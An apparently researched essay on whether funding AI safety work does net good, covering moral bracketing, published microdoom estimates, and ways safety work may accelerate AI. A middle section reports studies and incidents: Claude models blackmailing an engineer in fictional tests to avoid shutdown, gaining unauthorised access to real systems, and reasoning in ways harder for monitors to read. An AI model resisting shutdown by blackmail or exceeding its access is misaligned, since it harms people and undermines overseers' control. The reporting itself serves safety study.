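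Kollin and colleagues think bracketing generally favors near-term causes because we are usually more clueless about distant effects. They argue that pointing to lasting conditions such as extinction doesn't help, because we still don't know how our actions affect the chance of reaching them. They cite our unawareness of other routes to catastrophe and Friederich's examples of backfire, and so expect bracketing to set aside the long-run benefits of preventing catastrophe. A donor needs good evidence about the sign of d + S to reject this conclusion.

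### Which groups count?

Before the paper appeared, DiGiovanni objected to bracketing because we can divide up an act's effects in many ways. We could consider only the lives that bednets save and bracket the rest. We could just as well consider only one possible future full of happy people, which the donation makes less likely by raising the risk of extinction, and bracket everything else, including the lives saved. Similarly, the donor could consider only the futures in which the group's test stops a dangerous release, or only those in which a former trainee speeds one up.

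The top-down method rules out this kind of cherry-picking because it uses every maximal bracket-set. But different sets can yield different rankings. If one act might help Ann and the other might help Bea, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown, then Ann and Bea each form a maximal bracket-set and the method doesn't rank the acts.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that shared second prize in the August competition, offers a principled way to divide up effects. It argues that altruism is concern for individual people, so we should first ask what each person's whole prospect supports, counting near and distant effects alike, and only then combine the answers. In the earlier example, Ann would object to B on her own behalf, and neither Bea nor Cal has a settled objection to A. On this view we should choose A, even though B always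 gives the larger total.

The competition's judges liked the argument but doubted that people are easy enough to pick out. In comments published by Aldred and Tremlett, Mogensen proposed the name Twiggy for whoever would get 20 under B. Choosing A is certainly worse for Twiggy, so Ann is no longer the only person with a clear complaint.

Clifton's worry applies directly to safety work. Suppose a future person, Alice, will exist and be happy only if humanity avoids a catastrophe. If we count her welfare as zero in futures where she never exists, her interests favor whichever act makes her existence more likely. There may be trillions of people like Alice, and if we can't tell how the grant affects the risk, adding up their interests makes the comparison indeterminate again. Impartial Partially replied that people who never exist have no level of welfare, not even zero, which would let us leave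 Alice's interests out of the comparison. But the author wouldn't apply this to someone who would exist only to suffer terribly, because her suffering is surely a reason against creating her. The author accepts that the comparison is sometimes indeterminate and doesn't try to say how often this happens in practice.

Clifton has suggested using regions of space and time in place of people, which makes it easier to set the distant future aside, though he regrets that regions don't seem to matter morally. DiGiovanni thinks moments in people's lives may be better candidates than whole people, but he doubts that any well-motivated version of this approach can guide our choices, since even bednets are probably good for some far-future people and bad for others.

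Bracketing can also rank three acts in a circle, because it may set aside different beneficiaries in each comparison. Someone who followed it naively could make a series of trades that left her worse off than when she started. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out any plan that does worse on ordinary consequentialist grounds, then applying bracketing only to the plans that remain. They admit that their version may fail to recommend gathering information when it should. This is a serious gap for the donor, because a study of former trainees might be what allows bracketing to count the reduction in risk again.

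### Bracketing moral views

In October 2025 DiGiovanni proposed *metanormative bracketing*, which applies the same idea to moral views. If the impartial view can't rank two acts, it gives the donor no reason to object to either, so she can decide by the views that do rank them, such as those based on honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni argues that views are a less arbitrary unit than consequences, because people who are unsure about morality already compare views. But he grants that no way of counting them is obviously correct. Honesty and loyalty could be two views or two parts of one, and in some cases the answer changes which acts are permissible. Impartial Partially adds that his rule works from the top down, so a view that can't rank two acts may still affect the result when combined with others. The essay argues that if having no complaint is a good reason to leave out a view, it is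 an equally good reason to leave out a person, as the bottom-up method does.

The donor might also give some weight to Lewis's position. A best guess of even a small positive d + S, multiplied by 10²⁴ future lives, could then outweigh every other view she holds, and bracketing would not change what she does. DiGiovanni replies that this figure isn't comparable to the benefits of a near-term project just because both are counted in lives. He thinks the reasons behind the figures also matter, and that a guess about the far future is a poor reason to act. Lewis has more confidence in such guesses, so he has less reason to discount the figure.

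## How far safety work moves the probability of catastrophe

A best guess about d + S has to include a guess about d. The donor's figure so far, 10 in a billion for $1 million, is Greaves and MacAskill's estimate scaled down proportionally. It combines several guesses, which she can check more easily if she separates them.

### Four factors

The direct effect of a project is roughly the product of four things:

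- the *baseline risk*, which is the probability of an AI catastrophe without further safety work;
- the *avertable share*, the fraction of that risk that all further safety work together could remove;
- the *project's share* of that achievement;
- the chance that nobody else would have done the same work.

The table shows their product for a billion-dollar programme and for one researcher. The numbers are invented, and the researcher is assumed to do one ten-thousandth of all the safety work done in time to matter.

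| | $1 billion programme | One researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 10% | 10% |
| Avertable share | 20% | 20% |
| Project's share | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance nobody else would have done it | 50% | 30% |
| Direct effect | 1 in 1,000 | 6 in 10 million |

The programme's last three factors multiply to 1%, the same share of catastrophes that Greaves and MacAskill expect $1 billion to avert. Their estimated change in the probability of catastrophe, 1 in 100,000, is a hundred times smaller than the programme's only because they assumed a baseline risk of 0.1%.

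The researcher lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99994%. She can be deeply worried about AI and still accept that figure, because even if catastrophe were certain without further safety work, her reduction would be only ten times larger, at 6 in a million. The reduction is small mainly because thousands of other people work on the same problem.

### Is it a Pascal's mugging?

Some people distrust arguments for AI safety work that rest on a number as small as 6 in 10 million, because they think these arguments resemble Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. You don't believe him, but he can always promise enough to make the expected value of giving him the wallet positive. Most people think you should keep it anyway.

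*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) argues against the common view that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, is high. In its thought experiment, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that he can, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. This is unpersuasive because what matters is the probability that handing over the wallet makes the difference, and you can infer very little about that from a high baseline risk.

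Thornley thinks AI safety isn't a mugging because his readers' chances of averting a catastrophe are high enough. His reason is that they are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is rough, because short chains of acquaintance connect many people to the same president. Such a chain shows that a person could have some influence, but not how much.

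One commenter on Thornley's post thought he had misread the people he was criticising. According to the commenter, when these people say that p(doom) is high, they are usually discussing whether a government or society should act, and they assume that a society could reduce the risk a lot if it tried. Thornley accepted that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated when the question is about the world or the US government, but thought it much too doubtful for that when one person is choosing a career.

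Another commenter changed the story so that many people can hand over their wallets. Each wallet contributes only a little, but together they are sure to bring about heaven. If everyone refuses because their own contribution is tiny, everyone goes to hell. The commenter concluded that the worry about mugging fails wherever many small actions add up to a large change, and that this includes AI safety.

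That seems right, provided the actions together reduce the risk by a large amount, which depends on what share of the risk can be averted. But harms add up too. If each of 10,000 safety workers raised the risk by a net one in a million, together they would raise it by one percentage point.

People often take small probabilities seriously outside AI. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2023) gives the example of airline pilots, who practise for engine failures that few of them will ever see. He estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on at most one in a million flights. A pilot who skipped a briefing would probably still cope in an emergency, so each briefing lowers the chance of a crash by perhaps one in a million or one in a billion. We still admire pilots who do the briefings, and we don't think they are falling for Pascal's mugging.

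The comparison with airline safety shows that a small reduction in risk can be worth pursuing. But airlines have decades of accident investigations to show which precautions help. The donor has no such record for AI safety work, and she could be funding work that makes catastrophe more likely.

### Published estimates

People who estimate the effect of safety work sometimes use the *microdoom*, a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. The researcher in the table averts 0.6 microdooms, and the donor's original figure of 10 in a billion equals 0.01 microdooms.

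The unit comes from *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, an older post whose author calls its models "extremely naive and simple". The author assumed that the field had 350 people and that an ideal field of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, with diminishing returns along the way. One more career then averts 49 microdooms. We can reproduce this with a logarithmic curve that starts at zero with one person and reaches 20 points with 100,000:

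0.2 / (350 × ln 100,000) ≈ 0.00005.

On the same curve, the average member of the field averts about 290 microdooms, six times as many as the newcomer. Dividing the field's total impact by its headcount therefore overestimates what one more person adds. The post's other model assumes that 10% of the people have 90% of the impact, which means an average member of the top tenth has 81 times the impact of an average member of the rest. An estimate for "a researcher" is thus a poor guide to the impact of the particular people a grant will support.

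These figures are out of date because the field has grown. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from his estimate of 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical group was growing by about 21% a year and the other by about 30%. At those rates, the total would reach around 1,450 by December 2026.

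McAleese found organisations with an AI search tool and then estimated their staff from their websites. Critics replied that this misses people who do safety work outside organisations known for it, especially in universities and in China. One said his research centre had about 18 technical people, but McAleese had counted 10. There was also some overcounting. A member of a Cambridge centre that McAleese had put at 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI.

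The logarithmic curve gives about 16 microdooms for one more career with 1,100 people, and about 9 with 2,000. The headcount alone therefore reduces the old estimate by a factor of three to nearly six, even if the 20-point figure is correct.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* uses a field of around 2,000 people, a number its author heard in several conversations. In its median case, five years of work by 2,500 people has a 50% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. The expected reduction is 2.5 points, or 10 microdooms (millionths of the probability of extinction) per researcher. In the low case, 10,000 people work for 20 years for a 1% chance of a one-point reduction, or 0.01 microdooms each. The two cases differ by a factor of 1,000, of which a factor of 250 comes from the guess about what the whole field can achieve.

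The most detailed recent calculation is *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania. The student assumed that each doubling of total research to date removes 5% of the risk. A graduate who works for 3.6 years before human-level AI arrives would add about 1.7 researcher-years, adjusted for inexperience, to a total of about 15,000. The student put the baseline risk at 0.75% and the chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job at 30%.

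The result was a career worth $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's recommended charities. At $4,000 per life and 90 billion present and future lives at stake, that implies a shift of about 0.04 microdooms. (The inputs given in the text multiply to about half of this, so the student's calculator probably uses a different setting somewhere.)

The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and that 0.75% was lower than any individual member's forecast. The student admitted not knowing where the number came from, suspected that other inputs were wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Because the estimated effect is proportional to the baseline risk, replacing 0.75% with 25% makes the effect about 33 times larger.

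A million dollars might pay for one researcher for about five years, so the first estimate in the table is roughly comparable to the others.

| Estimate | Project | Microdooms averted | Source of the avertable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill (2021) | $1 million | 0.01 | Their own judgment |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low case | One researcher, 20 years | 0.01 | Author's guess |
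| *What is the expected value* | One career of 3.6 years | 0.04 | A forum comment |
| The same, with a 25% baseline risk | One career of 3.6 years | 1.3 | A forum comment |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, median case | One researcher, 5 years | 10 | Author's guess |
| *Microdooms averted*, older, field of 350 | One career | 49 | An assumption |

All the estimates in the table pass a test from another older post, *How much does work in AI safety help the world*. The post notes that fewer than 10 billion people are alive and that together they seem to have a lot of influence over the future. It concludes that if a career in AI safety has much less than a one in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, there are probably better ways to use one person's share of that influence. Even the lowest estimates are a hundred times higher than that threshold.

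But the highest estimate is about 5,000 times the lowest, and nobody used data to estimate what share of the risk could be averted. The student acknowledged this, writing about how much safety research helps: "Nobody has measured it empirically."

### Do the methods work?

The closest thing to a measurement comes from attempts to improve the behaviour of current AI models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the company's Claude models in fictional situations where Claude could protect itself or reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong. In one, Claude learns that it is about to be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him.

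The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples very similar to these tests, all showing an AI that does nothing wrong. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. They then got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text, using conversations quite unlike the tests, in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

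Training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, so it was much less useful than one would judge from the scores. Training on the advice conversations did improve the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. A donor who funds a group to work on detecting deception should therefore ask whether a company could train its models to pass the group's test.

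*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that earlier training affects what a model learns later. Two models given identical alignment training, meaning training intended to produce the right goals and conduct, could still end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about their intended behaviour.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic researcher gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier paper, in which Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carry over to unfamiliar situations, at least in the older and smaller models they mostly used, but that the obvious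 method doesn't. Lindsey describes how such training usually turns out, which is probably the better guide to what an average project will achieve.

Events outside the laboratory also suggest caution. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet in July 2026 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier reports on its models, so knowing about them had not been enough to fix them. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are weaker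 evidence about ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says they had minimal real-world impact.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind has moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on problems where it can measure progress. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

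One of his reasons is relevant to the donor's grant. Companies can look for deception by reading the reasoning a model writes down, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If the donor's group relies on written reasoning, its test may stop working before anyone needs it. A test that examines a model's internal activity might become more valuable for the same reason.

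AI can now do some of this research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of failure, such as deception and violations of privacy. It found fixes for all ten that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. Automated research could increase the avertable share by making much more research possible. It could also reduce a human researcher's direct effect, because Claude might have found the same fix. Some of the ten problems may remain unsolved, since training can improve a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

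All this evidence comes from models that can't yet cause the catastrophe in question, which is the larger difficulty. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this and add that nobody has solved the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger writes that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remains very worried about future ones. The experiments give good reason to think that the avertable share is above zero, but the donor can't infer from them whether it is nearer 1% or 50%.

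### Small, or small beside the side effects?

The claim that safety work hardly changes the probability of catastrophe could mean that d is small in absolute terms or small compared with S. Only the second meaning bears on whether the direct effect outweighs the side effects. A low value for one of the four factors makes d small, but it does not necessarily make the side effects small.

This example uses the researcher from the first table, whose direct effect is 600 in a billion, and assumes her side effects come to −300. The next table shows two ways her direct effect could be ten times smaller.

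| In billionths | d | S | d + S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | −300 | 300 |
| She does a tenth as much of everything | 60 | −30 | 30 |
| Safety methods work a tenth as well | 60 | −300 | −240 |

Suppose a safety researcher's work does more good than harm. If she did a tenth as much of everything, she would also train fewer people who might leave for capability work and add less to her partners' reputations, so her effect would be tiny but still good. If her methods turned out to be weak, her trainees would leave with the same skills and her partners would gain the same reputation, so the total would become negative, even though harms that depend on success, such as the earlier release of a system that has passed her test, would shrink. Her being one of thousands of people in the field is therefore a poor objection to her work, and evidence that alignment training generalises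 poorly is a much better one.

A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* argued that it is very hard for AI safety work to be neutral, and that even nonsense does harm because it takes up attention.

A low baseline risk, as with Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%, also makes the comparison less favorable to safety work, because it reduces the benefit but not the harm done in futures that would have been safe anyway.

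Another commenter quoted the default settings of a calculator from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Those settings give a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance that the effect is good if it has one. Good outcomes are therefore 2.3 times as likely as bad ones, so the expected effect is good unless the bad outcomes are at least 2.3 times as large. The 96.4% chance of no effect makes the expected effect small but doesn't change whether it is good or bad.

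The student's model originally left out harm. After a commenter pointed this out, the student suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is 9% minus 1%, or 8%, so the direct effect easily dominates. But this assumes that harm is unlikely and no larger than the benefit, and the donor wants to find out whether that is true. The commenter, who thinks that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, wasn't sure the formula would help. The commenter advised people to stay out of the field until they can explain why its past work has been harmful and how they will avoid doing the same.

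## How growth of the safety field may speed up AI

Safety work may bring dangerous AI systems closer in several ways. Money meant for safety and people concerned about it can help start AI companies, and training programmes can supply those companies with recruits. Methods that make a model better behaved can also make it a better product and easier to sell. Warnings that AI will soon be very powerful can encourage investors to fund it. If advanced AI arrives sooner as a result, researchers and governments will have less time to prepare.

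### How much acceleration cancels a benefit

Suppose that a year's delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. Bringing advanced AI forward by a year would then raise it by one point, and smaller shifts would count in proportion. Write r for the fall in risk from a year's delay. A programme with direct effect d breaks even when it brings advanced AI forward by

t = d / r

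years. If the programme lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, t is a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. If it lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000, t is about 37 days. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured r, and the answer changes a lot with it.

| Fall in risk from a year's delay | Break-even for a 1 in 100,000 benefit | Break-even for a 1 in 1,000 benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 3.7 days | 1 year |
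| 1 point | 9 hours | 37 days |
| 5 points | 2 hours | 7 days |

Greaves and MacAskill expect $1 billion to reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000, but it would be unfair to apply the nine-hour break-even point to their estimate. That figure assumes a year's delay removes a whole percentage point of risk, which is impossible under their assumed total risk of 0.1%. It is safer to express both effects as shares of the total risk. Their $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. If a year's delay would remove 10%, the $1 billion breaks even at a speed-up of a tenth of a year, or about 37 days, whether the total risk is 0.1% or 10%. The donor's $1 million breaks even at a thousandth of that, about 53 minutes.

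The estimates below are based on a 10% risk of catastrophe, which falls by one percentage point for each year AI is delayed. On those figures, $1 billion of average safety spending lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000.

### Paying for a company and founding one

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. OpenAI was then a small non-profit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. It had approached the foundation about funding for safety research, but the foundation instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member.

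The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than any group that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast looks very good now, but it doesn't show whether the grant made OpenAI safer, which the foundation listed on the grant page as a question for later reviews.

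Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue, so without the $30 million grant it would probably have carried on with somewhat fewer staff or less computing power. At the average rate for safety spending, $30 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by 3 in 100,000, which a speed-up of about 26 hours would cancel. The foundation hoped for much more than the average because of the board seat. If the seat achieved little, 26 hours is a small margin for a grant to a company that went on to lead the industry.

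The foundation also disclosed on the grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave the foundation unusually good information about OpenAI, but made it harder for anyone involved to judge the possible harm impartially.

In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose. Its co-founders have pledged to give away $37.8 billion in shares, more than 1,200 times the OpenAI grant.

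Only part of Anthropic's progress counts as acceleration, because its founders were already building language models at OpenAI and most of them would presumably have continued. The extra speed comes from the investment that a second company attracted and from having another strong team at work. Nobody has a good estimate of how large this effect is. If it amounted to three months, Anthropic would have to lower catastrophe risk by a quarter of a percentage point in other ways to offset it.

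Defenders of the field's record also argue that anyone who blames early safety advocates for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should credit them with the researchers, institutes and public concern that grew from the same advocacy. This is fair, but it requires comparing two very large and uncertain effects.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

The best-documented dispute about acceleration concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose between a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers the second rates highly. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought aligning more advanced systems would require something like it. Developers also found it useful for turning a text predictor into an assistant that people want to use.

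Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until they have put basic solutions into practice, and that more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. He guessed that his RLHF research and his part in early language-model training had together brought powerful AI forward by "a few days", and that this work put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI most, but not in the top ten.

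If speeding up AI by a year raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, speeding it up by three days raises the risk by about 8 in 100,000, or 82 microdooms. That is more than the highest published estimate of what an ordinary safety career averts, which is 49 microdooms. Christiano's career was not ordinary, and he may well have done more good than that.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano posted, thought the harm was far greater. He estimated that ChatGPT added $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but said he could probably accept it after learning that Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion only 2–5% of the total.

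They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI. Christiano thought that not releasing it would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI and the race to bring in less careful companies. If each year of speedup adds one percentage point of risk, Christiano's range adds 0.02 to 0.08 points and Habryka's adds 0.15 to 0.31. With an average benefit, the OpenAI grant would break even if it were responsible for 4–16% of ChatGPT's effect by Christiano's estimate, or 1–2% by Habryka's.

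The larger disagreement was about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano thought the chat format, free access and the public's ignorance of recent progress mattered more. He also thought that training on well-written sample dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF. Habryka thought it would have been much harder to stop a model trained that way from saying embarrassing things.

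Commenters proposed two tests of how much difference RLHF had made. The first compared an OpenAI model trained without full RLHF to a successor trained with it. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, but the successor may also have had better training data. The second was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Habryka called it "economically unviable" because it behaved so erratically, and he relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. One reply was that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Neither case isolates the effect of RLHF, so the question remains open.

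Christiano was confident that someone would eventually have developed RLHF. Habryka was less sure, because Anthropic was the only other leading lab he knew of that had set up its own version. One critic argued that if Christiano was right, his work was neutral at best, because its benefits would also have come anyway. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He is right, but timing matters for the harm as well. If his team brought RLHF forward by a year, it brought forward a year of safety research that builds on RLHF and a year of better products. The benefit depends on how much safety researchers did with the head start. Christiano conceded that he had expected the follow-up research to work on much smaller models than it did, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on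 something else in the meantime.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

RLHF was safety research that also had commercial uses. Some other work labelled safety research may actually be capability research, and funding it would speed up AI without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for signs of this in the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety.

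The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine each model's scores into one capability score. These capability scores captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near that level adds little to what those tests already measure.

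| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −31% |
| Not flattering the user (sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

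Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely track general capability. A company can raise its scores on these by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. The Brier score, a measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure that rewards only calibration had a correlation of 20%.

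The study shows that capability raises many safety scores, but not that working on safety raises capability. Still, if funders reward a group for a higher TruthfulQA score, the group can easily get one by making its model more capable. Safety work may still speed up AI even when its scores correlate weakly with capability. Jailbreak resistance, for example, makes a model easier to sell, and the correlation doesn't measure how much revenue that adds.

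Later work suggests that "around half" is a rough description of 2024's benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One popular bias test agreed better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. When companies report only one bias score for a new model, it often comes from this test.

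In a smaller audit of tests for AI agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that one test's correlation with capability depended on how the test was scored. In this test, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A score that credits both catching unsafe records and clearing harmless ones correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, while a score for clearing harmless ones alone correlated at 0.16. The second figure had been 0.85 when only nine models were included, which is a reason for caution about any result from a few dozen models, including the 26 in the 2024 study. The paper also found that models with more general knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so capability does not seem to be solving that problem by itself.

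The donor can ask her group to run the same check on its test for deception. If more capable models score better whether or not they are more honest, she may be paying to make models more capable.

### Where the trainees go

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Bergal, who works on that team, bases much of her case on a 2023 survey of 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work on catastrophic risks. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites the funder's survey as evidence that the field would have grown much less without such efforts. The respondents were not a random sample, and they knew that a funder was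 running the survey. 80,000 Hours was itself among the influences named most often.

Still, the stories that Bergal collected strongly suggest that the programmes have some effect. Neel Nanda, now a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted an offer from a trading firm. Marius Hobbhahn says that his company, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wouldn't exist without the MATS training programme.

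Programmes meant to move people into safety work can also move people into AI companies by accident. For example, a student who would have gone into finance might join a fellowship, learn to train models, meet people from the leading companies and take a job making their models more capable. Critics had made this complaint often enough that Ryan Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, listed it among the concerns his programme took seriously.

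Judging by the available figures, few fellows do this. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that, in a 2024 survey, 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Three alumni chose "AI capabilities", and two of them described working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed a smaller group and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but there was no clear case of someone who had planned to join one doing so.

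MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. Large majorities reported working for AI safety organisations, but MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to respond. People who had left for capabilities work had little reason to answer. Alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people) and strengthening their CV (30), both of which would also help someone get a capabilities job.

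A MATS staff member has put the ratio at eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities, and guessed that the programme would break even with one in safety for every hundred in capabilities, or perhaps every ten. We can test that guess with invented figures. The researcher in the earlier example lowered the risk by 6 in 10 million, after allowing for a 70% chance that somebody else would have done her work. If speeding up AI by a year raises the risk by one percentage point, a speed-up of 32 minutes would cancel her contribution, and eight such researchers could offset a speed-up of about four hours by the one in capabilities.

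Suppose that 10,000 people build more capable AI and that progress is proportional to their number. One more person working for five years brings advanced AI forward by a ten-thousandth of that time, or 4.4 hours. If the company had a 70% chance of hiring someone equally good anyway, this falls to 1.3 hours. The eight safety researchers then do about three times as much good as the one who left does harm. But each person in capabilities still offsets the good done by two or three safety researchers, while the staff member expected each safety researcher to make up for at least ten people in capabilities.

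Most of this gap comes from d. A safety researcher who averts 10 microdooms, the median case in an earlier estimate, can offset nearly nine hours of AI speedup, or the work of about seven people in capabilities. Progress probably also grows less than proportionally with the number of researchers, which would reduce the harm further.

What the trainees would otherwise have done matters just as much. Someone who would have built capable models but moves into safety adds to safety work and leaves one fewer person advancing capabilities. The alumni surveys count people by where they ended up, so they can't show how many would have built capable models instead. Job titles are also an unreliable guide to what people work on, because a person on a company's safety team may spend much of the week making its product more reliable.

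### Warnings as advertisements

To warn people about advanced AI, one first has to persuade them that it is possible and may come soon. An investor who accepts this may conclude that whoever builds it will make a great deal of money. The risk of catastrophe may not deter the investor, because everyone would share that loss while the profits would go to the owners. A founder may also decide to build advanced AI, reasoning that if someone is going to do it, it should be someone careful. OpenAI's original mission was to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely.

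There is much less evidence for this route than for the others. Nobody has measured how much investment any book or open letter about the dangers of AI led to, and investors may have had several reasons. Such warnings probably had a larger effect when few investors thought about advanced AI at all. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release, and after that investors had little need to hear from safety researchers that AI could be valuable. Another warning today therefore probably adds little to investment, and the effect of the early warnings is a poor guide to the harm that new ones would do.

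### A small part of a large industry

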